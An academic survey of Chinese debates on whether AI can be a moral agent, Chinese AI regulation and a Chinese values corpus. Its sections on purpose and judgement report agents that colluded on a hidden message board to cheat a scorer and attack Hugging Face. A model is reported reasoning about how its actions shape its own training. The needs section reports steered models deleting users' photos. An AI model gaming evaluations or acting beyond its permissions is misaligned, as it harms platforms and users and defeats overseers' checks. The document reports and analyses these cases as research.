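*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment*, the 2026 reply, argues that symbiosis cannot replace top-down ethical design, and neither can "reason alignment", another bottom-up approach to building machine ethics. According to the paper, both need a "meta-value norm", a rule for judging more specific values.

The paper's norm is that goals and conduct should be universalisable, which means roughly that they are acceptable only if all humans and machines could act on them and still live together. Every particular goal remains incomplete and open to revision, but whoever wants to revise one must give the fullest reasons possible.

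This sets a limit that Xia's principle of recognition lacks. A machine community could keep its aim if it wanted the desert, because people can live elsewhere, but not if it wanted every source of fresh water, because nobody could live with that aim if others had it too.

The norm is harder to apply when an aim causes smaller losses. If machines wanted half the desert, where a few herding families lived, the two sides could share the planet but not that land. Somebody would also have to judge whether the reasons for revising a goal were good enough, and a superintelligence might argue better than any human judge even when it was wrong. If machines may revise every goal except the norm itself, humans have still chosen the highest value. The paper accepts this, since it treats symbiosis as part of value alignment, not as a replacement for it.

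### A contract with superintelligence

A research group at Fudan University has proposed a more detailed procedure for combining cooperation with human control. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Duan is among the group's advisers, as is Fu Changzhen, who argued in 2019 that robots lack natural feeling.

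The report calls artificial superintelligence (ASI) "a new subject" that is changing the forces and relations of production, and says it is no longer a mere tool. But it also says that AI is not a subject in law or ethics. It makes this second claim about chatbots, when discussing an American man who became attached to Google's Gemini and later killed himself, and whose father sued the company. The report considers the relationship dangerous partly because only the man had emotional needs, while the chatbot had no consciousness or moral agency. The two claims are consistent if the first is about future systems and the second is about present ones, but the report does not explain what would turn a chatbot into a subject.

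Yang and colleagues want to replace one-way alignment with "co-contracting", in which humans and machines develop the rules together under an "intelligent contract". In their design, the machine stops when it detects a moral conflict it cannot resolve. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public then decides the case, and its ruling becomes a new rule for the machine.

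The machine looks for conflicts by measuring surprise. It compares how well its working model and a reference model predict each piece of text, and adds up the differences:

*friction = sum of (working model's loss − reference model's loss)*

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what came next. If the working model gave a word a probability of 1/8 and the reference model gave it 1/2, their losses in base 2 are 3 and 1, and the friction rises by 2. Once the total friction passes a threshold set by people, the machine stops for a check.

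But surprise is a poor measure of moral difficulty. A poem in an unfamiliar dialect might surprise the working model without raising any moral question, while a routine letter evicting a family might raise one and still be easy to predict. The group wants the system to catch more than 90% of conflicts, but people could only measure this if they already knew which cases were conflicts.

The second part of the design keeps contradictory rules from justifying unrelated actions. Suppose a robot must break down a door to rescue someone, but the law protecting property forbids it. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. From "I may break the door", the robot can infer "I may break the door or flood the house". From "I may not break the door", it can then infer that it may flood the house. The Fudan group uses a logic with four values: true, false, both and neither. If "I may break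 the door" is both true and false, its being false no longer rules out its being true, so the last step fails and the robot can set the conflict aside for the committee.

This prevents a bad inference, but if the house is on fire, waiting for a committee has the same result for the person behind the door as deciding not to help. The committee would need to settle such cases in advance, and the robot would have to recognise a new emergency as one of them.

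The word "contract" is also misleading, because the machine cannot refuse the terms and humans always have the final say. The group uses the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame to argue that a contract would let people condemn a machine that discriminates or invades their privacy. They want citizens to be able to demand explanations and help renegotiate the rules. They also extend the blame to the machine's owners, developers and operators, who can apologise, pay compensation and change what they do. The report gives no comparable account of what the machine would owe anyone it wronged.

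## Whether machines could meet each view's conditions

Authors in this debate set seven conditions for moral agency: creativity, purpose, self-awareness, needs, compassion, a place in social labour, and the ability to fill a role with judgement. No author requires all seven. Some conditions are factual, and a machine could meet them through what it does or through a feature that engineers could find. Others are definitional. If a subject has to be human, as Wei and Li and colleagues hold, no discovery about machines could show that one is a subject. Several conditions can be read either way, so an author can switch to the definitional reading if machines appear to meet the factual one.

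### Creativity

Yuan (2021) wrote that AI cannot use a method outside the range its algorithm sets, let alone invent anything new. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946.

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs in many directions. On a grid of whole-number points, you can travel a distance of 5 by going five steps along, or three along and four up. Choosing a distance with many such routes and shrinking the grid until that distance equals one gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős thought this would happen with every arrangement. The model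 found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero.

It did this by replacing the grid with a series of increasingly complicated number systems. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof in Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Thomas Bloom explains there that people had missed it because finding it required spending a long time on the problem, seriously trying to disprove what Erdős believed, expecting that generalising the old grid might help, and knowing the right part of number theory. Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas.

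Yuan could reply that the model only combined existing tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". But one of Yuan's examples of human creativity is the train, which combined the steam engine with rails when both already existed. The result also does not look like a lucky accident, because *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second AI system that reached the same central idea while working offline through 15 rounds of exploration.

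Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve problems that were harder to explain away.

Yuan could also reply that whatever a model does must lie within the range of its algorithm. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park 2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle, a method that nobody had taught it and that its designers had not expected. If this still counts as following instructions, Yuan's claim is merely true by definition.

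### Purpose

Yuan denied that AI has the kind of purpose Marx's architect has. But in July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents pursued a plan that nobody had given them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found in the records.

The agents were working on separate hacking exercises. One decided it could not solve its exercise legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

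The plan could still be the agents' own even though people set up the score they were pursuing. An apprentice who forges a certificate to get a job is also pursuing something other people set up, and the forgery is still his plan. The incident also weakens Liu Haijun's claim that machines without interests of their own cannot come into conflict with people, since nobody directed the agents against Hugging Face.

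Whether a machine can plan is therefore a factual question, and AI agents can. Marx thought people can also choose what to aim at, which is a more demanding condition. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Daniel Litt contrasts mathematicians, who follow their curiosity to a few questions, with AI systems, whose best results have come from working through lists of problems. OpenAI had chosen the list that included Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

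A finding from Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, comes closer to what Marx meant. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this model sometimes reasoned about how its actions might affect later training, in tests that did not mention training. For instance, it considered whether a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and what kind of agent it wanted to be. This resembles Marx's claim that people change themselves through what they do. But the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, not choosing new ones. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit came from reward-seeking during training.

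Neither case shows that the systems have needs. The German constitution forbids certain amendments to itself, but nothing goes well or badly for the document. Some of the July agents deliberately ended their own runs to send the others information about the scorer, which doesn't look like the result of a need to go on existing.

### Self-awareness

Yuan says that AlphaGo did not know it was playing Go. A language model can name the game it is playing, but it might only be repeating information from its input. Researchers therefore test for introspection, meaning that a system can report things about its internal states that an outsider could not work out from its words alone.

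*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the best-known test. Researchers record the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, and add it to a model's activity during a conversation. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. Lindsey found that models sometimes answer both questions correctly.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. At the best point in the network for injecting the concept, Qwen detected it in 54% of usable trials and Llama in 32%. Neither reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time and Llama at most 13%, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald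 conclude that the models can detect something unusual but can't reliably identify it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models even notice a change inside themselves. They added trials in which an ordinary prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models still often reported an injection. They also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number rose too high, which nobody would call self-awareness.

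Other researchers are more positive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that detection persists across many kinds of prompt. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models know things about their own future behavior that outsiders cannot infer, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces reports of injected states to internal components that regulate them. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results mixed overall.

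The textbook also describes classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes. Those people were still moral agents despite their poor introspection, so it would be unfair to require better of a machine. Responsibility seems to require knowing what one is doing and what will follow from it, and researchers can test for that knowledge. Wei, however, requires a subject to be conscious of itself, and researchers cannot yet test whether a machine is.

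### Needs

Yuan has in mind needs like those for food and beauty, not the sense in which a server needs electricity. If only biological needs count, the condition excludes machines by definition, except perhaps the vulnerable, self-maintaining machines that Xia describes. The more interesting factual question is whether anything can go well or badly for a machine.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for something like pain in 25 open models by comparing their internal activity on sentences about painful situations, including grief and humiliation, and on similar sentences without pain. In every model they found a pattern that separated the two. They then strengthened this pattern in specially trained versions of Qwen and offered them buttons with harmful effects, such as deleting the user's photos or the model's own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).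 The models pressed these buttons in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% when the pattern was not strengthened.

A need normally works differently. An injured animal may accept a disadvantage to get a painkiller, but the models chose harm even when pressing the button brought them no benefit. Tagliabue and colleagues think the pattern disrupts the models' avoidance of harm more than it makes them seek relief.

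Asking models whether they feel pain doesn't help much to establish whether they do. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added the same pattern to models' internal activity while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest model named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a simple statistical test could detect the pattern in its internal activity almost perfectly. With a little extra training, two smaller models learned to report the state every time. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent, and a trained report shows that the state is present but doesn't establish that it is painful.

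These experiments can show whether a state works like pain. Concluding that the machine has needs also requires assuming that a state that works like pain is bad for the machine, which philosophers dispute. Recent evidence has weakened the needs condition less than any other condition in the Marxist argument from practice.

### Compassion

Machines already express concern well. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, pooled 13 of them and found that raters scored ChatGPT about two points higher for empathy than healthcare professionals on a ten-point scale. In one of the best-known studies, which *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* summarises, clinicians rated answers to 195 questions from patients without knowing who had written them. They judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, but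 under 5% of the physicians'. However, the studies in the pooled review used written answers, which leave out any concern a doctor may show with a look or a pause, and the raters were often not the patients themselves.

People also care where the concern comes from. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies. In the first, 152 people imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each situation, they chose a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks, "human" or "AI". They chose human replies more often but rated the AI's replies higher when they did choose them. The pattern held in the other three studies, including one with some replies by trained crisis responders and another that used participants' own experiences.

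*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites nine studies in which 6,282 participants found identical AI replies more empathic when they thought a human had written them. This fits Fu Changzhen's distinction between natural feeling and mere reaction, because people seem to want someone to feel for them as well as say the right thing. But this is evidence about what people value, and it can't show whether the machine feels anything.

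The experiments on pain offer a little evidence about what happens inside the models. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the pain pattern responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering, while the patterns for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. If the finding is right, these models represent a user's distress but not as their own pain, whereas in Wang Yangming's account of *ren* we feel harm to others as harm to part of ourselves. Ferrara found support for the difference in some of the models' earlier layers but the opposite in the late ones, so the difference may not persist through the models' processing. Even a model that represented a user's distress as its own pain might feel nothing, and researchers have no agreed way to find out.

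Han and colleagues, who work at a hospital, a medical college and a school of Marxism, avoid the question of whether machines can be moral agents by asking who is accountable. They draw on the ethics of traditional Chinese medicine to argue that benevolence and sincerity are duties of clinicians, developers and institutions, not properties that engineers can build into a model. In their view, a chatbot may acknowledge a patient's fear, but a doctor the patient can identify should answer for advice that needs clinical judgement.

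### A place in social labour

Companies now give AI agents work they would otherwise pay people to do, and according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. If social labour meant only contributing to production alongside others, agents would meet the condition, as would working animals such as oxen.

For Marxists, relations of production also include who owns what, who works for whom and who gets the proceeds. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture illustrates these relations. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author and has no human co-authors, although one person used the model and two others checked the result. The model gets neither credit nor pay. In the mathematicians' companion paper, Victor Wang wonders whether the people whose published work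 the model probably used ever expected a company to profit from it. The people and the company can make claims on one another, but the model seems to be a means of production, much like a power loom.

But the model can't be a tool just because it lacks pay or property. Enslaved people had no wages and often no legal property. Marxists still rightly count them as people in a relation of production, and an especially brutal one, although Varro, a Roman writer on farming, classed them as "talking" tools, alongside oxen and carts. Pay wouldn't make the model more than a tool either, since a law letting AI agents keep their fees wouldn't change the agents themselves.

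A slave was a party to the relations of production partly because the master could starve, threaten or cheat him. If nothing can go badly for an AI agent, nobody can exploit it, whatever its legal status. Whether AI agents have a place in these relations therefore depends largely on whether they have needs, and the number of hours they work is not enough to decide the question.

The July incident gives some support to Cheng and Chen's view that machines have a moral practice of their own. The agents developed a practice together, although it was a practice of cheating. They shared methods and divided up the work, and hundreds of them took up an attack that one of them had started.

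### Judgement in a role

JeeLoo Liu's first rule for robots is to fulfil an assigned role faithfully, and her later rules add flexible judgement. Whether a machine meets this condition is a factual question, since people can watch it work. By her standard the July agents did badly, because an agent that could not solve its exercise legitimately could have said so.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, helps to explain such failures. It distinguishes knowing an action's consequences from being restrained by that knowledge. A model may be able to describe the damage a break-in causes and still give that damage little weight after working for a long time to get past an obstacle. The essay cites recent incidents as some evidence of this.

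Many people have the same fault. A nurse who steals morphine knows what it may do to her patients, and she is a moral agent because we can blame her for it. An agent's misconduct is therefore a reason not to trust it with the job, but does not show that it is incapable of acting wrongly. This is a problem for Ho's behavioural test, because a robot that behaved badly would fail it and not count as a moral subject, even though people who behave badly still do.

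Wu Tongli's test has the opposite problem. The July agents judged their situation independently and adjusted their rules, so the ingenuity that made them dangerous would apparently also qualify them as moral subjects.

The table below shows whether machines could meet each condition. "Met in behaviour" means that some current systems do what the condition describes, whether or not they feel anything.

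| Condition | Fact or definition | Result in late 2026 | Positions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Fact, unless everything a program does counts as following instructions | Met in behaviour | Yuan must give up the claim or turn it into a definition |
| Purpose | Planning is a matter of fact; what makes an aim a machine's "own" is partly a matter of definition | Planning met in behaviour; free choice of final aims not met | Yuan's claim becomes narrower; Liu Haijun's reassurance about conflict fails |
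| Self-awareness | Reporting on internal states is a matter of fact; Wei's requirement that a subject be human is a definition | Reporting partly met in behaviour; consciousness not testable at present | Yuan's AlphaGo example no longer represents AI in general; Wei's position stays the same |
| Needs | Definition if only biological needs count; otherwise fact | Biological needs not met; whether anything can go badly for a machine not testable at present | None; the argument from practice now depends mainly on this condition |
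| Compassion | Fact | Expressed concern met in behaviour; felt concern not testable at present | None; Fu and Peng still disagree only about machines that might feel |
| Place in social labour | Work is a matter of fact; what counts as being a party to the relations of production is largely a matter of definition | Work met in behaviour; being a party not met | Cheng and Chen gain some support; *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* keeps its main point |
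| Judgement in a role | Fact | Adapting to a situation met in behaviour; reliable faithfulness to a role not met | JeeLoo Liu has more reason to keep robots' roles narrow; Wu Tongli's test looks too easy |

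## What law, training data and surveys treat as Chinese values

Companies in China have to give their models some values now, even if philosophers leave open whether machines are moral agents. Regulators tell companies which values to respect, and researchers have tried to turn the official list into data for testing and training. Neither regulators nor researchers have made much use of the philosophers' theories of agency, and surveys suggest that the public has its own concerns.

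### Harmony in the 2019 principles

In June 2019, a national expert committee published eight principles for responsible AI. DigiChina (2019) translates the first as "harmony and friendliness". Under this principle, developers should serve the well-being of humanity, conform to human values and "promote human-machine harmony".

The phrase gives little support to Peng Guoxiang's hope of friendship with machines. The committee does not explain it, the rest of the principle deals with security, human rights and misuse, and another principle requires AI to be controllable. The word "harmony" is also weak evidence of Confucian influence. Harmony is an old Confucian ideal, but Hu Jintao's government had also used "harmonious society" as a slogan in the 2000s. In the *Analects*, the noble person seeks harmony without simply agreeing, whereas the committee does not ask for machines that disagree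 with people.

The sixth principle calls for a system that defines the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries, but it does not list AI itself among the responsible parties. Including beneficiaries goes further than Duan Weiwen's model, because an investor who profits from a biased tenant-screening program might have to answer for it without having built or run it. Marxists could welcome this, along with the committee's warning against data and platform monopolies. But the committee proposes open competition as the remedy for monopoly and does not mention common ownership.

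### The core socialist values

The 2019 principles were only guidance, but the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have bound companies that offer such services to the Chinese public since August 2023. Article 4, in the English text that the policy database AGORA reproduces, requires providers and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. Four are for the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four are for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four are for individuals (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship).

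These names give a model little guidance. Suppose a user asks whether to report his father for tax fraud. The rule of law suggests that he should, while harmony might suggest that he shouldn't. When Confucius discussed a son who had testified that his father stole a sheep, he said that where he came from, upright fathers and sons covered up for each other. A model that put the rule of law first would contradict him, even though integrity and harmony both sound Confucian.

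The list is not very Marxist either, despite its name. It includes equality and justice but not the ownership of machines or freedom from alienation, so a company could train a chatbot to praise all twelve values and still use it to replace half its staff.

Article 4 is much more specific about what models must not produce, such as calls to overturn the socialist system, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Companies can check an answer against these bans more easily than against "harmony", so the bans may well influence models more than the values do.

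Article 9 makes providers responsible for what their models write, as "producers of online information content". If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher, the law treats the company as the producer of that claim. A company that finds illegal content must also stop it, report it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Retraining repairs the model rather than punishing it, and the company remains responsible, much as Li and colleagues recommend.

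### Rules for AI companions

The newest rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional support. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of these measures on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other departments in April 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that the measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to customer-service programs and work assistants only if these involve continuing emotional interaction.

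The final measures ban content that goes against the core socialist values. They also ban "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Providers also may not please users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them of the time every two hours, and let them leave easily. If a user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

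These rules would restrict the always-available friend that Bella Pei Wang criticises. They protect users and their human relationships, and do not address whether the chatbot has interests of its own. The statement that AI is not a natural person does not by itself rule out legal liability, because a company is not a natural person either and can still be sued. But the measures make the provider responsible for safety throughout the life of the service. If someone's life or health suffers and no other law sets the penalty, the fine is between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, a small sum for a large company. An order to shut the service down would be more serious.

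The draft required training data to fit the core socialist values and reflect "fine traditional Chinese culture". Regulators kept only the first requirement in the final version, so companies do not have to show that their data is Confucian or otherwise traditional. The second requirement would have been hard to enforce, since traditional culture includes both Confucian mourning rites and the story of Zhuangzi drumming on a basin after his wife's death.

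The draft also prohibited services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. The final version instead prohibits virtual relatives and partners for minors. A company may therefore be able to offer an elderly widow a chatbot that talks like her late husband, as long as it follows the other rules and tells her that the chatbot is AI, though she may forget this within minutes if she has Alzheimer's disease.

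In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services and Its Realisation"), Dong and Wang (2026) would consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. They also find it unclear whom the measures regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The distinction would matter if a small company created the "husband" using a model rented from a large one.

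In *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), Xin Yanyan (2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws treat companion AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. Xin argues that the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and the risk as one to their social relationships, and that it requires values to be built into the product.

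The Chinese approach resembles Confucian ethics, which also begins with relationships. But an American doctor worried about lonely patients could recommend the same two-hour reminder without drawing on Confucian ideas. Marxist influence is less evident. The measures let guardians limit what minors spend, but do not address whether private companies should profit from loneliness.

### A corpus of Chinese values

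A company that has to respect "harmony" needs examples of harmonious behaviour. In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to provide them by building a Chinese Values Corpus, which they later revised and renamed *C-VARC*. The corpus groups the 12 core socialist values into national, societal and personal ones. The researchers drew on earlier literature and experts to expand these 12 into 50 derived values. The revised corpus has 257,609 rules, each combining a judgement with an action, such as "Helping the underprivileged is commendable behavior."

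About 27% of the initial rules came from two English-language collections, which the researchers filtered with a Chinese language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Only 3% came from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and more than half came from other web pages. Some of the corpus's Chinese values are therefore rules from mainly Western sources that passed a filter, and the corpus does not isolate what is distinctive about China. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people in China and the West both think it is good to help the poor.

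Forty people checked 36,000 of the rules. They judged whether each rule conflicted with the Chinese value framework, regardless of their own opinions. Their instructions gave the example of a rule that it is good to share ideas about paying surrogate mothers, with the recommended replacement "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles." The reviewers' decisions mostly matched, which shows that they applied the framework consistently but not that it reflects public opinion.

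Some of the rules sound Confucian. One is that respect for the elderly and care for the young are essential to a civilised society, and another is that family unity is the foundation of social harmony. Others express loyalty to communism, for instance that its ideals are worthy of respect. But someone could accept all these rules without accepting Yuan's claim that machines do not take part in practice, or Fu Changzhen's claim that they lack natural feeling.

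Concrete rules seem to work better for training than the names of values alone. Wu and colleagues had a model write two sets of 5,000 questions and answers, one from just the names and the other from the names and rules. They trained two small models on each set. On a Chinese test of moral judgement, Qwen3-8B scored 86.1% after training with the rules and 83.1% without them. Llama-3.1-8B, an American model, scored 66.0% with them and 53.1% without.

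### How rules become dilemmas

The corpus can also generate moral dilemmas. The researchers' procedure has three steps:

1. One model measures how similar two rules are in meaning, and the researchers keep pairs that score above 0.5, so that both rules are about roughly the same subject.
2. A second model estimates the probability that the rules contradict each other, and the researchers keep pairs above 0.8. This leaves 80,901 pairs.
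3. Qwen2.5-72B writes five situations for each pair. Each situation has one option that follows the first rule, one that follows the second and one distractor, which makes 404,505 dilemmas.

Some pairs conflict, such as "You should value human life over animal life" and "All species deserve to survive." But the second model also gave "Respect everyone" and "You should respect dogs" a 99% chance of contradicting each other, although a person can do both. For such pairs, the model that writes the situations has to invent a conflict.

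The researchers gave 10,998 of the dilemmas to 17 models, and at least two models disagreed on 65% of them. In one dilemma, which set a child's wishes against the parents' authority, the Chinese models Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek sided with the child, while the American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sided with the parents. One case is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that Chinese models will give parents as much authority as many Confucians would.

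### What five annotators can show

To find out whether the corpus fits Chinese judgements, the researchers chose six sensitive themes on which its rules differed from those in the English collections. They wrote 170 situations, each with an option based on a corpus rule, one based on an English rule and a distractor. In the first version of the paper, seven models preferred the corpus option in over 70.5% of cases, and five Chinese annotators agreed with the corpus 87.5% of the time. The revised version gives average results for each theme:

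| Theme | Situations | Seven models chose the corpus option | Five annotators chose the corpus option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | 35 | 72.0% | 96.4% |
| Prejudice | 5 | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Politics | 50 | 57.1% | 86.0% |
| Firearms | 35 | 86.1% | 98.2% |
| Drugs | 15 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Suicide | 30 | 95.7% | 96.8% |

In the revised version, annotators' overall scores for agreement with the corpus range from 87.5% to 98.2%. These scores give each theme equal weight, so the five situations about prejudice count as much as the fifty about politics.

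Many of the choices were easy. One was between "Do not sell drugs" and "It's fine to sell drugs", and most people anywhere would probably choose the first. The models differed much more on the political situations, which paired rules supporting communism with rules opposing it. The three Chinese models chose the corpus option 80–86% of the time, and the four American models chose it 25–47% of the time. The annotators' rates also varied, from 68% to 96%, and people in China may be cautious about how they answer such questions.

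Five annotators can show that the corpus's judgements make sense to some Chinese readers and reveal disagreements that the researchers should look into, but they can't show what most people in China think. Even if only 55% of the population agreed with a rule, five randomly chosen people would all agree with it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also recruited their annotators through online postings, not at random. Without annotators from other countries, the results can't show that a judgement is distinctively Chinese either.

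In the first version, Wu and colleagues concluded that the results confirmed the corpus's "universality". In the revised version, they say their framework should not be taken as universal or as covering everything people in China value.

### Which AI values the public cares about

*Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public* (Zhang, Zhou and Zheng, 2025) uses 1,052 responses to an online questionnaire from 2023. Respondents rated nine values connected with AI, and how widespread, important and lasting they thought such value issues were. Zhang, Zhou and Zheng combined the last three ratings into a measure of "value sensitivity" and calculated how strongly each of the nine values predicted it.

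Transparency came first, followed by fair algorithms, job security, clear responsibility, human subjectivity, emotional balance and "value choice". Information security and the environment had no significant effect.

This shows which ratings went together with high overall sensitivity, not what people care about most. If every respondent had given information security the same high score, that score could not have predicted any differences between them, even though they all cared about it. The average ratings for the nine values were very close, between 3.48 and 3.79 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too quick to conclude that information security received less attention. They also recruited people partly by convenience and through other participants, so the sample may not represent the country.

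The results still suggest how public concerns relate to the philosophers' positions. "Value choice" means making AI's goals and decisions fit human moral standards, which is close to value alignment. It was the weakest of the seven significant predictors. The result for job security fits Marxist concerns, but people who have never read Marx also worry about losing their jobs. "Human subjectivity" comes from the same word as *zhuti*, but here it means keeping people's needs and rights central and doesn't concern whether a machine could be a subject. The researchers chose the nine values in advance, drawing partly on the American psychologist Abraham Maslow and the German philosopher Max Scheler, and respondents could not add others such as filial piety or public ownership.

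### Chinese and Western attitudes to chatbots

The most detailed recent comparison concerns companionship. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) reports two studies by Dunigan Folk and colleagues with 1,659 participants in total. The first included 675 students in Canada, 419 with an East Asian background and 256 with a European one.

The East Asian students were more open to chatbots than the European students, but they still clearly preferred people. Both groups expected to enjoy a warm conversation with a friend much more than one with a chatbot, by 1.60 standard deviations in the East Asian group and 2.85 in the European group. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large.) The students also read about someone who felt emotionally connected after a conversation.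 Both groups were more unnerved if the other party was a chatbot than if it was human, by 0.62 standard deviations in the East Asian group and 0.99 in the European group.

The second study surveyed 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States. The Chinese and Japanese participants viewed conversations between humans and chatbots more positively than the Americans did. The Chinese were also the most likely to attribute human characteristics to technology, followed by the Japanese. All the answers concerned hypothetical situations, and people may react differently to a chatbot they actually use.

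Folk and colleagues suggest that religions with animistic roots, which find spirit or sacredness in nature and objects, may explain the difference. They mean Shinto and Buddhism, not Confucianism, though Wang Yangming's sympathy for roof tiles might seem to fit with these traditions. In the first study, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in animistic belief. The East Asian students did attribute more consciousness to robots, and Peng and Fu also treat a machine's inner life as important. But this attribution accounted for about a tenth of the difference in how much the groups expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, so most of the difference must have another cause.

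These measures don't show whether people think a chatbot can deserve blame or be wronged, since someone can enjoy talking to a machine without believing either. Research on trust doesn't settle this either. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (2026) found that beliefs about the honesty expected of people affected Chinese participants' trust in both humans and AI, but Americans' trust only in AI. The study links this to China's stricter social norms. That would fit a Confucian emphasis on shared conduct, but many societies without a Confucian tradition also have strict norms.

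Earlier surveys found that Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to connect with it, than European Americans did. African American respondents resembled both groups. If people without a Confucian upbringing share some of these attitudes, Confucianism probably does not fully explain them in China.

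## What each view implies for choosing alignment targets across cultures

A company that sells the same care assistant in Shanghai, Toronto and Lagos must decide what the assistant should follow when the people around it want different things. Philosophers in the Chinese debate mostly ask what machines are, and only some say what engineers should align them with. For the rest, we have to infer an answer from their views.

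### Five possible targets

Instructions are the simplest target because anyone can check whether a system obeyed them. But people can give conflicting or harmful instructions.

Preferences cover more, since people leave most of what they want unsaid. A system that satisfies preferences also lets people judge what is good for their own lives, so nobody has to write an official theory of the good life. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out a mathematical argument for this target by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI, chooses consistently enough for a utility function (a number for each outcome) to represent what they prefer. Suppose also that people agree on how likely each outcome is, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility for an outcome *x* must be a weighted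 sum of people's utilities:

*U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)*

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi thought they should be equal, because someone who did not know which of these people she would be should assign the same probability to being each of them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions behind aligning AI with people's preferences. People often cannot rank two very different goods, such as a career abroad and a life near their parents. Their preferences also adapt to what they think they can get, and comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires a moral judgement as well as mathematics. The raters who help train language models usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. Developers then pool the ratings, so if most raters fail to notice an insult to a minority, the model learns to treat the insult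 as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence of what people value, and would align each system with standards for its social role.

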